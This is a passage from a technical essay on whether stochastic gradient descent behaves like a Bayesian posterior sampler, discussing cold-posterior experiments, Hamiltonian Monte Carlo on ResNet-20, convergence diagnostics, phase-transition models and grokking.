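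The network has to be extremely wide for this to work. For n examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the required width under standard scaling is n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deeper networks. With 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion units for one hidden layer and about 10¹⁴ units per layer for deeper networks. The theorem also covers only squared error and smooth activations. Its conclusion can hold even when mixing is very slow, because a sampler can reach the loss floor in one phase and never visit another phase with the same loss.

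In Oberweis and Cayci's theorem, the fast fall in loss depends on the weights not exploring. They model minibatch noise in continuous time and scale the network's output so strongly that small changes in the weights are enough to fit the data. With high probability, the weights then always stay within a fixed distance of their random starting point. The loss converges exponentially fast, and the run finds a solution near where it began.

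## Experiments comparing SGD with samples from the posterior

To test directly whether SGD samples the posterior, one can train many networks with SGD, draw many others from the posterior, and compare the two collections. They can match in their weights, in the functions they compute, or only in their average predictions. Matching weights imply matching functions, which imply matching average predictions, but the reverse implications don't hold. For example, ten networks that all give a label probability 0.5 have the same average prediction as five that give it 0.9 and five that give it 0.1, although the two collections share no function. A clear mismatch at any level is therefore evidence against SGD sampling the posterior, but a match in functions or average predictions is only weak evidence that the weights match.

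Researchers have compared weights mostly in small models, such as the regression problems of Mandt and colleagues and the two-moons networks of Hennick and De Baerdemacker. The best-known experiments on larger networks compare functions or predictions. They date from 2020 and 2021 and are now out of date, since their image and text classifiers are far smaller than current models.

### How often SGD finds each function

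In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) estimated the probability that SGD finds a given function and compared it with the function's posterior probability. They turned every dataset into a two-class problem and defined a function by the labels a network gives to a small test set, usually of 100 inputs. To estimate SGD's probabilities, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each run after the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) that left no training errors, and counted how often each set of labels came up.

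Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process. As the layers of a network with random weights grow wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance can be calculated from the architecture. This limit is the Gaussian process, and conditioning it on the training data with squared-error loss takes only linear algebra. They sampled outputs from the conditioned process and used their signs as labels. With cross-entropy loss they needed a cruder approximation, with a likelihood of 1 for networks that fit every training label and 0 for all others. That posterior is the prior restricted to networks with no training errors, so it resembles a very cold posterior more than the one at T = 1.

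The most detailed comparison used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained to tell odd from even on 10,000 MNIST digits. In a million samples from SGD and a million from the posterior, 913 functions appeared in both. These accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's, and a function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and fairly correlated for an LSTM (a network for sequences) on film reviews and a small network on ionosphere measurements. Adam and three other variants of SGD gave similar results.

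Mingard and colleagues stress that the 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions have an average probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Comparison with this average somewhat exaggerates how remarkable it is that the probabilities under SGD and the Gaussian process agree within a factor of ten, because they also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. A classifier that gets each image right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, labels all 100 correctly with probability 0.13. Any two such classifiers would agree on the probability of the all-correct function, which is 29 orders of magnitude above the average. SGD and the Gaussian process also tend to get the same images wrong, and about equally often, which is more informative than their agreement on the probability of a single function.

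SGD no longer matched the posterior closely when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The average error was then 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that appeared in both samples held 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so SGD found nearly all the functions that were likely under the posterior, but most of its runs ended on functions absent from the posterior sample. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the posterior being less concentrated on a few simple functions. The likelihood may also have contributed, because a squared-error posterior can treat a wrong label as noise, depending on the assumed noise level, whereas SGD ran until it fit every label.

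Training settings also affected the test error. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and a fourfold increase in the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The Gaussian process has no batch size or learning rate, so it can't account for these differences. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but doubling the error rate matters to anyone who uses the network.

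### Why agreement on functions does not extend to weights

The Gaussian process describes only outputs, so it can't be used to compare weights. Many weight settings compute the same function, and SGD and the posterior can distribute probability among them quite differently. In the earlier model that multiplies its input by w and then by u, SGD ends near |u| = |w|, while the posterior spreads along the whole curve where uw is constant. The two distributions of uw can still be close. Two networks can also agree on 100 test inputs and differ on others, especially unusual ones.

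The runs stopped at the first epoch without errors, which probably left no time for repeated moves between phases, so the match also does not show that SGD had reached its stationary distribution. Mingard and colleagues offer a different explanation. If some functions occupy vastly more of weight space than others, training probably also leads to them from a larger set of starting points. They compare this with evolution, where a search often finds common structures first simply because they are common.

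If this is right, SGD can resemble a posterior sampler in function space without premise 4. But the argument is a heuristic, and it works only if differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training. This requirement is consistent with the failure on random labels, where the differences were smaller. The argument also gives no reason to expect SGD to select correctly between two phases with similar posterior probability.

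### The cold-posterior effect

The cross-entropy loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the networks that went into it. So if single SGD networks routinely have a lower loss than the prediction averaged over the posterior, they cannot be typical draws from the posterior.

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) reported such a result at T = 1. The researchers studied a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and a CNN-LSTM, a text classifier, on IMDB film reviews. They sampled networks using SGLD with momentum, a preconditioner and a step size that repeatedly fell to zero, then averaged the predictions of 27 networks for CIFAR-10 and 7 for IMDB. On CIFAR-10 the averaged predictions improved greatly once T was below 0.1, and at T = 0.0001 they were still better than those of a single SGD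 network. On IMDB the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at temperatures below 1 is called the cold-posterior effect.

Wenzel and colleagues divide both the log likelihood and the log prior by T, whereas the tempered posterior defined earlier keeps the prior fixed. Their prior gives every weight a variance of 1, so at T = 0.01 the prior variance shrinks to 0.01. An improvement at low T in their experiments may therefore come from counting the data more heavily, from a tighter prior, or from both.

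In theory, T = 1 should be best on average if the prior and the model correctly describe how the data arose. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on small networks with ten units per layer, using artificial data generated by networks drawn from the prior. Either the experiments on real data violated those conditions, or the sampler was at fault.

### What might cause the effect

Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler for several possible failures. The random fluctuations of the momentum and the weights matched the intended temperature, and the sampler agreed with a more exact one on the small artificial problems. Temperatures below 1 remained best at all batch sizes from 32 to 256, so minibatch noise was not the main cause of their advantage. These checks make gross errors unlikely, but they cannot show that a ResNet-20 sampler has visited all the important regions, because a sampler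 in equilibrium within one phase would also pass the fluctuation checks.

Some approximations of the posterior can create a cold-posterior effect. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies an approximation that ignores correlations between weights. If two weights each have posterior variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, a prediction equal to their sum has variance 0.2. The approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19, so the sum has variance 0.38, and cooling to T = 0.53 restores the correct value. The exact posterior gives the correct variance without cooling. The same T would make a prediction based on the difference of the weights far too confident, so cooling corrects the approximation only for some inputs.

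Data augmentation may also explain the effect. Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, as the ResNet-20 did. If the copies together carry as much information as two independent pictures but the likelihood counts them as one, the posterior underweights the data, and T = 0.5 corrects this. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation. The effect disappeared, and they concluded that it was largely an artefact of augmentation.

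Augmentation cannot explain the IMDB result, because the CNN-LSTM was trained without it. On the same task and architecture, Izmailov and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and got the best accuracy and likelihood at T = 1. They used a different sampler and a narrower prior, with a variance of about 1/40 compared with 1 for Wenzel and colleagues. Cooling the wider prior to T = 1/40 gives it the same variance as the narrower one, and that temperature is within the range Wenzel and colleagues found best. The prior may therefore explain part of the disagreement, although Izmailov and colleagues found that its width had fairly little effect on their own results.

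Later experiments also suggest that data augmentation is not the only cause of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that augmentation is enough to produce the effect but not necessary for it. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022), augmentation slightly reduced the effect.

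*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) proposes that a cold posterior is the correct posterior for curated data. Suppose that an image enters the dataset only if three labellers agree. If the model gives a label probability p for one labeller, the probability that all three choose it is p³. The log likelihood should then count three times, which amounts to T = 1/3. Adding label noise to CIFAR-10 weakened the cold posterior effect, as the theory predicts, but *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* simulated the labellers with trained networks and found no such effect when only the training set was curated.

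Wenzel and colleagues suspected that their prior caused the cold posterior effect. A ResNet-20 with weights drawn from that prior puts nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which nobody would expect of a useful classifier. In simpler networks, the effect also grew with depth and width. Their experiments with smaller training sets, where the prior should matter most, gave conflicting results on the two tasks.

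*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the cold posterior effect implies underfitting, whatever its cause. Cooling moves probability toward weights with lower training loss, so if test predictions also improve, the posterior at T = 1 was not fitting the training data closely enough. A wrong prior or likelihood can also cause overfitting, in which case cooling does not help, so the result narrows the possible causes but does not show which of the remaining ones is responsible. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reviews the earlier work and concludes that there are several causes, all of which seem to involve underfitting or an overestimate of the noise in the labels.

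No work from 2025 or 2026 has reduced these explanations to one. *Priors Matter* (2025) compared five temperatures in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from its own trials, and found that colder posteriors performed better on small video games, with 50 runs each. It also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, the temperature stops affecting predictions as the dataset grows. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the cold posterior effect as a reason to question both priors and sampling methods. Augmentation probably explains much of the original CIFAR-10 result, while the prior, the labels and the sampler probably matter to different degrees elsewhere. These results don't establish the temperature at which SGD samples, because it need not be the temperature that gives the best predictions.

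### Sampling the posterior at any cost

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to try to sample the posterior as accurately as they could, however much computation it took. HMC treats the weights as the position of a frictionless particle on a surface whose height is minus the log posterior density. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum, follows its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the error in those steps. The particle can travel a long way in one iteration, while a Langevin sampler takes a random walk.

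They chose the length of the motion so that, on a Gaussian as wide as the prior, the particle would complete a quarter of an oscillation, which would make its new position independent of the old one. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, the motion takes 70,248 steps, each requiring the gradient over the full training set.

For CIFAR-10 they ran three chains of 290 iterations and discarded the first 50 of each. The chains ran on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. One of their SGD runs took 500 epochs, so the same computation would have been enough for about 120,000 such runs.

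The table compares HMC with methods that need less compute, all using the same ResNet-20 without data augmentation. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of 50 separately trained networks. "Agreement" is the share of test images that a method and HMC label the same way, and "distance" is the average total variation distance between their predicted probabilities. In the HMC row, both measures compare one chain with the other two.

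| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Distance | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

HMC was the most accurate of these on ordinary test images. Its large lead over a single SGD network is not evidence that the network differs from a posterior draw, since averaging hundreds of draws would beat one of them anyway. (Nor would it impress a practitioner. Wenzel and colleagues' single SGD network reached 92.2% with augmentation and the full training set.)

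The deep ensemble is the fairer comparison, because if each SGD run were a draw from the posterior, the average of 50 runs should predict much as HMC does. On ordinary images it nearly does, and it comes about as close as SGLD, a method designed to sample the posterior. Even perfect draws would differ somewhat from HMC, because 50 networks is a small sample. On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, HMC loses 19 percentage points of accuracy and the ensemble loses 11, and they agree on only 79% of labels. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the SGD networks and the HMC samples probably compute noticeably different kinds of function. Izmailov and colleagues tuned weight decay for SGD separately from the prior for HMC, which may account for some of the difference.

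### How to tell whether the chains have converged

All of this assumes that HMC sampled the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked with R-hat, a standard diagnostic that compares several chains with one another. Take any quantity, such as one weight or one predicted probability. Let W be the average variance of that quantity within a chain, and V the variance between the chains' means. For three long chains,

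R-hat ≈ 1 + (4/3) × V/W.

If every chain covers the same distribution, V is small and R-hat is close to 1, but V is large if the chains are in separate regions. An R-hat below 1.1, a common threshold, means that V is less than 7.5% of W.

About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very high one, so the chains were in different parts of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that HMC mixes well in function space and imperfectly in weight space, and they find no evidence against convergence in the predictions. Their conclusion is slightly generous for CIFAR-10, where one chain predicts a different label from the average of the other two on 6% of test images.

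As Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge, R-hat has a more basic limit because it compares chains with each other and not with the posterior. In the earlier example of a small ball in 20 dimensions, three chains that start outside the ball would give matching results and an R-hat of 1, even though an entropic barrier would keep them all out of the ball, which holds half the probability at T = 1.

### Do the chains favour small-volume minima?

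One objection to the study is that its chains do not sample the posterior. Exact Bayesian averaging should generalise at least as well as SGD, the objection goes, so a worse result points to a faulty sampler. The high R-hat values for some weights would be a sign of this. Good mixing in function space is not enough, because the posterior is a distribution over weights, and a simple function has high probability because many weight settings compute it. The chains might move between basins without spending enough extra time in the large ones. They would then give too much weight to minima with little volume, which tend to generalise badly.

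R-hat values near 1 for predictions do not prove that each function gets its proper share of the probability, so that part of the objection holds. Its other steps are weaker, partly because HMC generalised worse than SGD only on corrupted test images, not on ordinary ones.

High R-hat values for weights are also expected in a network with interchangeable hidden units, even if the chains sample every function correctly. If two of these units have incoming weights of 1 and 3, one chain might settle with the units in this order and two chains with them in the reverse order. If each weight varies within a chain with a standard deviation of 0.2, R-hat is about 45 for both weights and 1 for every prediction. Matching units across chains before comparing their weights could distinguish this harmless failure to mix from a harmful one. So could computing R-hat for quantities that do not depend on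 the order of the units, such as the training loss or the size of each layer's weights.

Even if the chains failed to mix between regions with different functions, that alone would not determine which regions they overweight. The accept-or-reject step gives HMC the posterior as its stationary distribution, so a chain that moves between basins often enough spends time in each in proportion to its posterior probability. Frequent moves therefore cannot cause the error. If moves are rare, the share of samples in each basin depends on where the chains start and what they can reach. Chains from random starting points are more likely to enter large regions than small ones, and entropic barriers then keep them out of the small ones. The resulting bias could easily be the opposite of the one the objection describes.

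Bayesian averaging is the best method on average only when the prior and the model are correct. People use a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5 on every weight for convenience, not because they believe it describes image classifiers. The guarantee also doesn't cover corrupted test images when the training images were clean, so an exact sampler could have done just as poorly on those images. Izmailov and colleagues also found that cooling the posterior made the predictions much more robust to noise in the images, which would be unsurprising if the model were wrong about noisy images.

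The objection leaves real doubt about how HMC divided its time between distant regions, but it does not show that HMC spent too much time in small minima. The experiment is still the closest look from that period at the posterior of a realistic network, and its most reliable findings are those on which separate chains agree.

### Sampling near one trained network

If no sampler can cover the whole posterior with the available compute, one can sample locally instead. Local sampling starts at a trained network w* and keeps the sampler nearby, usually by adding a Gaussian prior centred on w*. The samples then only need to represent the region around w* correctly, so failure to reach other phases is no longer an error.

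People who want good predictions often combine local sampling with ordinary training. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that learn from many simulated datasets to make predictions on a new one. It trains a deep ensemble and starts a separate sampling chain from each member, so that the ensemble covers different basins and the chains cover the spread within each. With one chain per member, each basin's share of the samples depends on how often training ends there, regardless of its posterior probability.

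The other main use of local samples is to estimate the learning coefficient λ around a trained network, by supplying the average loss in the formula for λ̂ given earlier. The usual temperature is proportional to log n, which is about 14 for a million examples. Watanabe proved that the estimate at this temperature is unbiased in the limit of large n, provided that the sampler stays in a bounded region where w* is a minimum and no equally good point has a lower λ. In practice, a Gaussian prior discourages the sampler from leaving this region but does not prevent it, so the theorem's condition is not strictly met.

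### A benchmark with known answers

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested how well samplers estimate λ on deep linear networks, where they could calculate it exactly. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in succession. They can compute only linear functions, but with two or more matrices their minima are degenerate. The smallest example predicts abx. When the target is zero, its loss is a²b², which has valleys along the crossing lines a = 0 and b = 0. Recent results in algebraic geometry give the exact λ at the minima of much larger deep linear networks.

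Hitchcock and Hoogland also use these networks to show why the usual guarantees of global convergence do not apply. Proofs for SGLD typically assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the origin, or a similar condition. With N layers the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for N above 1 its gradient can grow much faster than that. For the loss w⁴ and η = 0.01, a gradient step from w = 10 lands at −30 and the next one at 1,050. Gaussian noise gives the sampler some chance of getting that far out from any starting point, so it must diverge eventually. But at T = 1 with 10,000 examples it normally stays within about 0.1 of the minimum, and divergence would take far longer than any real run. This may partly explain why local sampling works in practice. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the full explanation as an open problem.

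One study compared five samplers on deep linear networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, starting from minima with the lowest possible learning coefficient λ. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error in estimating λ was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. SGLD with RMSProp or Adam preconditioning was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between runs, and more often ranked networks correctly by λ. Most applications depend on this ranking because they track how λ changes during training.

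Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version of SGLD. When its step size is too large, its estimates become implausibly high and its loss visibly spikes, while the Adam version gets worse without any clear sign. The RMSProp version also gave steadier estimates than plain SGLD for the attention heads of a small language model, although nobody knows the true values.

No sampler was best in every case. On smaller networks, with up to about 10,000 weights, the researchers could also test less degenerate minima, where plain SGLD was accurate and both preconditioned versions overestimated λ. At the most degenerate minima, plain SGLD underestimated it. An omitted correction might contribute to the preconditioned versions' errors. Wenzel and colleagues note that a preconditioner that changes with the weights distorts the distribution unless a further term is added, and most people leave this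 term out because it takes a lot of computation.

The benchmark also tests only one number per network, the estimate of λ. In a quadratic well with two weights, λ is 1. A sampler could run at a temperature of 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, when the target is 1 in both. Its average loss would still be correct, so it would give λ̂ = 1, although its samples would have the wrong shape. The experimenter also chooses the starting point, so even a perfect score would not show whether SGD reaches the region around it with the probability the posterior assigns to that region.

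## Where training ends when the sampler has not mixed

If a sampler crosses between phases too slowly to equilibrate during training, the phase a run ends in depends on where the run started and how often it crosses. The final phase sometimes hardly depends on the posterior.

### A two-state model

Suppose that there are two phases, A and B. At each step, a run in B enters A with a small probability a, and a run in A leaves with a small probability b. If p(t) is the share of runs in A after t steps, it gains a(1 − p) and loses bp per step, so

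p(t) = π + (p(0) − π) exp(−t/τ), with π = a/(a + b) and τ = 1/(a + b).

Here π is the equilibrium share of A, and τ is the relaxation time, over which the memory of the start fades.

Suppose A holds 99% of the posterior, B holds the other 1%, and runs in B move to A at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per step. The relaxation time is then 99 million steps. If every run starts in B, only about 1% of runs are in A after a million steps. At that point, using the posterior to predict that a run is in A would be wrong for about 99% of runs, while predicting that it is still in B, where it started, would be wrong for about 1%.

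The table keeps the entry rate at 10⁻⁸ and varies the equilibrium share of A.

| Equilibrium share of A | After 10⁶ steps | After 10⁸ steps | After 10¹⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0% | 63% | 99% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 43% | 50% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2% | 2% |

After a million steps, the rows are almost the same even though their posterior probabilities are very different. The equilibrium share affects p(t) only through the exit rate b, which has little effect while hardly any runs have entered A.

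In this case, agreement between runs is not evidence of mixing. With 20 random seeds, there is an 82% chance that all 20 runs end in B, which would give the experimenter a reproducible result that contradicts the posterior.

A newly initialised network is usually in neither phase because its loss is still high, so p(0) is best read as the share of runs that enter A during the first descent. The scale of the initial weights, the order of the data and the early learning rate can all change this share. If half of the runs entered A during the first descent, the share in A after a million steps would be 50.5%.

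The posterior can still describe the weights within a phase. If SGD samples the local posterior of B, the networks that end in B will have the losses and spread of weights typical of that local posterior. The 99% of the probability that lies outside B does not affect them.

The model assumes constant crossing rates. This holds only if a run equilibrates within its phase between crossings and the training conditions stay the same. A falling learning rate violates the second requirement.

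### Learning-rate decay as cooling

Most training runs lower the learning rate toward zero. With isotropic noise, the temperature is proportional to the learning rate, so this decay cools the sampler. Cooling shifts the equilibrium toward phases with lower loss, but it also makes energy barriers harder to cross. The same metal can end up in different states depending on whether it is cooled slowly (annealing) or suddenly (quenching).

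For example, suppose a narrow phase has a thousandth of the volume of a broad one, and its nL is lower by log 1000 ≈ 6.9. The ratio of the narrow phase's mass to the broad one's is then 10^(3(1/T − 1)), which exceeds 1 when T is below 1. Suppose also that runs in the broad phase enter the narrow one at a rate of 0.01 × T × exp(−10/T) per step. The exponential represents an energy barrier of 10 in nL, and the factor T accounts for the smaller steps at a lower learning rate.

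| Temperature | Equilibrium share of the narrow phase | Relaxation time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 3% | 230 |
| T = 1.5 | 9% | 4,800 |
| T = 1 | 50% | 1.1 million |
| T = 0.8 | 85% | 28 million |
| T = 0.5 | 99.9% | 10¹¹ |

The next table starts from equilibrium at T = 2 and compares a quench with linear decay of the learning rate to zero.

| Schedule | Runs that end in the narrow phase |
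|---|---|
| Sudden drop to T = 0.5, then a million steps | 3% |
| Linear decay over 10⁴ steps | 6% |
| Linear decay over 10⁶ steps | 24% |
| Linear decay over 10⁸ steps | 67% |
| Linear decay over 10¹⁰ steps | 95% |

A run follows the equilibrium as long as it relaxes faster than the temperature changes. After that it freezes, and the final share of runs in each phase is roughly the equilibrium share at the freezing temperature. With a million steps, the runs freeze near T = 1.2, before the narrow phase becomes favoured. About three quarters of them end in the broad phase, which has almost none of the probability at the final temperature. Taking a hundred times as many steps lowers the freezing temperature only to about 0.9, because the rate of crossing between phases falls exponentially as the sampler cools.

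Slow annealing works in this example because crossings are frequent at T = 2. It would not help with an entropic barrier like that of the small ball in 20 dimensions. It can even be harmful if the noise differs between phases, as in the earlier two-well example, where a quench would leave about 8% of runs in the best well and slow annealing would leave almost none.

A network's loss often falls when the learning rate decays, but this doesn't show that the run has found a better phase. In a single quadratic well, the average loss is dT/(2n) above the minimum, so cooling lowers it even if the run never leaves the well. Wang and colleagues' cyclical sampler seems to have stopped moving between the two peaks of its target as it cooled. A better test would vary the length of the decay, keep the final learning rate the same, and check whether the runs divide differently among phases.

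### A posterior transition that SGD did not make

The posterior can also move from one phase to another as the dataset grows. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared such transitions with the changes that SGD makes during training. Their network compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then tries to reconstruct the inputs, of which only one is active at a time. It computes

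f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W has two rows and six columns and b is a vector of six biases. Each column is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. ("Superposition" means representing more features than there are hidden dimensions.)

Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons of arrows are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. In the 5-gon, five inputs have equally spaced arrows of equal length, and the network does not represent the sixth. The 5⁺-gon differs only in its small positive bias for the sixth input. The 6-gon represents all six inputs.

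| Arrangement | Learning coefficient λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes three free parameters, two for the new arrow and one for its bias, so λ rises by 3/2. The 5-gon should therefore have the lower free energy at small n and the 6-gon at large n. Chen and colleagues predicted that the switch would happen at n ≈ 600. They tested this by drawing posterior samples with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using ten datasets for each n, and found the switch between 600 and 700.

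This agreement must depend on more than the two leading terms of the free energy. Those terms alone put the switch near n = 445 or n = 1,010, depending on whether the loss includes the factor of ½ in the paper's likelihood. Chen and colleagues also warn that the samples were hard to classify for n below about 400.

They then ran SGD on datasets of 1,000 examples, a size at which the posterior already favours the 6-gon. Some runs started close to a 4-gon, and 400 others started from posterior samples for n = 100. The runs used minibatches of 20 and lasted 4,500 or 5,000 passes through the data, which is up to 250,000 steps. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched known critical points and dropped sharply between them. The estimated λ rose at each observed transition.

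Some runs went from a 4-gon to the 5-gon and on to the 5⁺-gon. Chen and colleagues never saw a run go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this was the clearest transition in the posterior. They suggest the transition may have a low probability per step. In the two-state model, if runs spend a total of S steps in a phase without leaving it, the exit rate is probably below 3/S.

The starting points limit the conclusion. Chen and colleagues started runs near a 4-gon so that they would pass through several critical points, and the posterior samples for n = 100, also used as starting points, are not typical initial networks either. The experiment shows that SGD can stay in a phase that the posterior has left, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary runs would reach the 6-gon during their first descent.

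### What the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis leaves open

Chen and colleagues state that Bayesian and SGD transitions need not be related, because high barriers or long distances can separate two phases. They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever training moves from one phase to another, the posterior makes the same move at some dataset size. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed but is inconclusive for two transitions between 4-gons.

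The hypothesis could be true even if SGD did not act as a sampler. A transition during training lowers the loss, and if it also raises λ, the free-energy formula will usually predict a posterior transition at some n. Gradient descent without noise could make such transitions by moving past a series of saddle points, each with a lower loss and a more complex solution than the last. Researchers have described such dynamics in deep linear networks, as the paper notes. We also can't infer from the hypothesis how long a transition takes or what share of runs will make it.

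The Bayesian theory describes how the posterior changes as the number of examples grows, while training reuses or consumes examples over time. Daniel Murfet, one of the paper's authors, told Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that applying predictions about one process to the other was not yet rigorously justified. He saw the link as a prediction to test, and cited language models with about three million parameters, whose training does divide into stages. He thought it was still unclear whether the same holds for very large models.

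### Grokking as a change of basin

In grokking, test performance jumps after a delay, while the training set stays the same. The posterior therefore stays the same too, so a posterior transition in n can't by itself explain the delay. The explanation must involve the training dynamics.

Cullen and colleagues make this separation explicit. In their account, several basins fit the training data almost perfectly, and λ determines which of them the posterior prefers. The optimiser determines when a run moves from a basin that memorises to one that generalises. They derive λ for networks with one hidden layer and squared activations, trained to add two numbers modulo a prime p. If the network has K hidden units and enough room for all of them to matter, the formula for a generic solution is

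λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 97 and K = 128, λ is 18,560, slightly less than half the number of weights. If a special solution uses fewer distinct units, the paper replaces K with that smaller number, provided certain conditions hold. A solution with 40 distinct units would then have λ = 5,800. With 4,700 training examples and equal losses, the term λ log n would favour it over the 128-unit solution by a factor of about e¹⁰⁸⁰⁰⁰.

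That number is a poor guide to the true posterior, because the expansion assumes far more examples than weights and here there are fewer. But even an accurate factor of this size would not let us predict the delay, because in the two-state model a very large ratio of occupancies can come from a very low exit rate even when the entry rate is also low. Cullen and colleagues report that estimates of λ during training track the onset of generalisation, which supports the claim that the network changes basins but doesn't show what causes the change.

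*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* leaves that mechanism to experiment, but Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose one in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that a network that groks is stuck in a metastable phase until minibatch noise carries it over an energy barrier. They tested this on deep linear networks with three weight matrices and a task with two features to learn. The product of the three matrices has rank 2 if the network has learned both features and rank 1 if only the stronger one.

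To trap a network, they first trained it with weight decay β = 0.361, slightly too strong for it to keep the second feature. They then lowered β to 0.32, where a rank-2 solution exists again, and continued training. Each network trained on 512 examples in minibatches of 64, so each epoch had eight steps.

| Start | Result |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Rank 2 after about 10 epochs |
| Rank-1 phase | Rank 2 after about 5,500 epochs |
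| Rank-0 phase | Rank 1 after more than 7,000 epochs, then a further long delay |

Randomly initialised networks did not get trapped and learned both features in about 80 steps, while those that started in the rank-1 phase took about 44,000. This clearly shows how much the starting phase matters, but the researchers deliberately started these networks there. In ordinary grokking, the network starts from random weights and would have to enter the metastable phase during training.

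### How strong is the evidence for noise-driven escape?

Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005 and found that the logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991), as the Arrhenius law predicts. However, they measured time in epochs, and every process takes more epochs at a lower learning rate, whether or not there is a barrier. If the escape time were simply proportional to 1/η, the same straight-line fit to their five learning rates would still give R² = 0.91. The data therefore fit a barrier better than this alternative, but by a much smaller margin than one might assume from the 0.991 alone.

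It is also unclear which phase had the lower regularised loss. The paper describes rank 2 as the global minimum at β = 0.32. But for a network with three matrices, its equations give the two phases equal loss at about β = 0.30, which is 84% of the β at which the rank-2 solution disappears. At 0.32, the rank-1 phase should therefore have the lower loss. The caption of the relevant plot gives β = 0.03 instead, where the rank-2 phase would have the lower loss. Whichever value is right, the starting point determined the phase for thousands of epochs, but it is less clear that the trapped networks were escaping to the phase that the posterior favours.

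A separate experiment with 25 training examples looks more like ordinary grokking. The training error fell to a plateau, the test error stayed higher, and both dropped when the network left the rank-1 phase after about 1,500 epochs. The stated minibatch size was again 64, which is larger than the training set. Unless the code drew examples with repeats, every batch contained all 25, so minibatch noise could not have caused the network to leave the rank-1 phase.

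Gradient descent alone could explain the delay. By a rough calculation, noise-free gradient descent takes around 1,500 steps to grow the missing feature if each matrix starts with a strength of about 0.01 along it. In that case, the delay would come from the network slowly leaving a nearly flat region, not from a barrier it has to cross.

The spread of the delays could distinguish between these explanations. In the two-state model, escape times are exponentially distributed, so their standard deviation across seeds equals their mean, and a run that has waited 5,000 epochs is no closer to escaping than one that has just started. Slow growth from similar starting points would give similar delays, and a sensitive measurement would show progress during the plateau. Ersoy and Wiesner used 50 seeds and report that escape times varied, so they should have enough data to compare the standard deviation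 with the mean.

The paper extends the account to nonlinear networks mainly by citing earlier work that found similar transitions under weight decay. Other explanations of grokking remain open. The paper cites one proposal that the obstacle is an entropic barrier, and a later study that found no such barrier and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass.

### Long training and low noise

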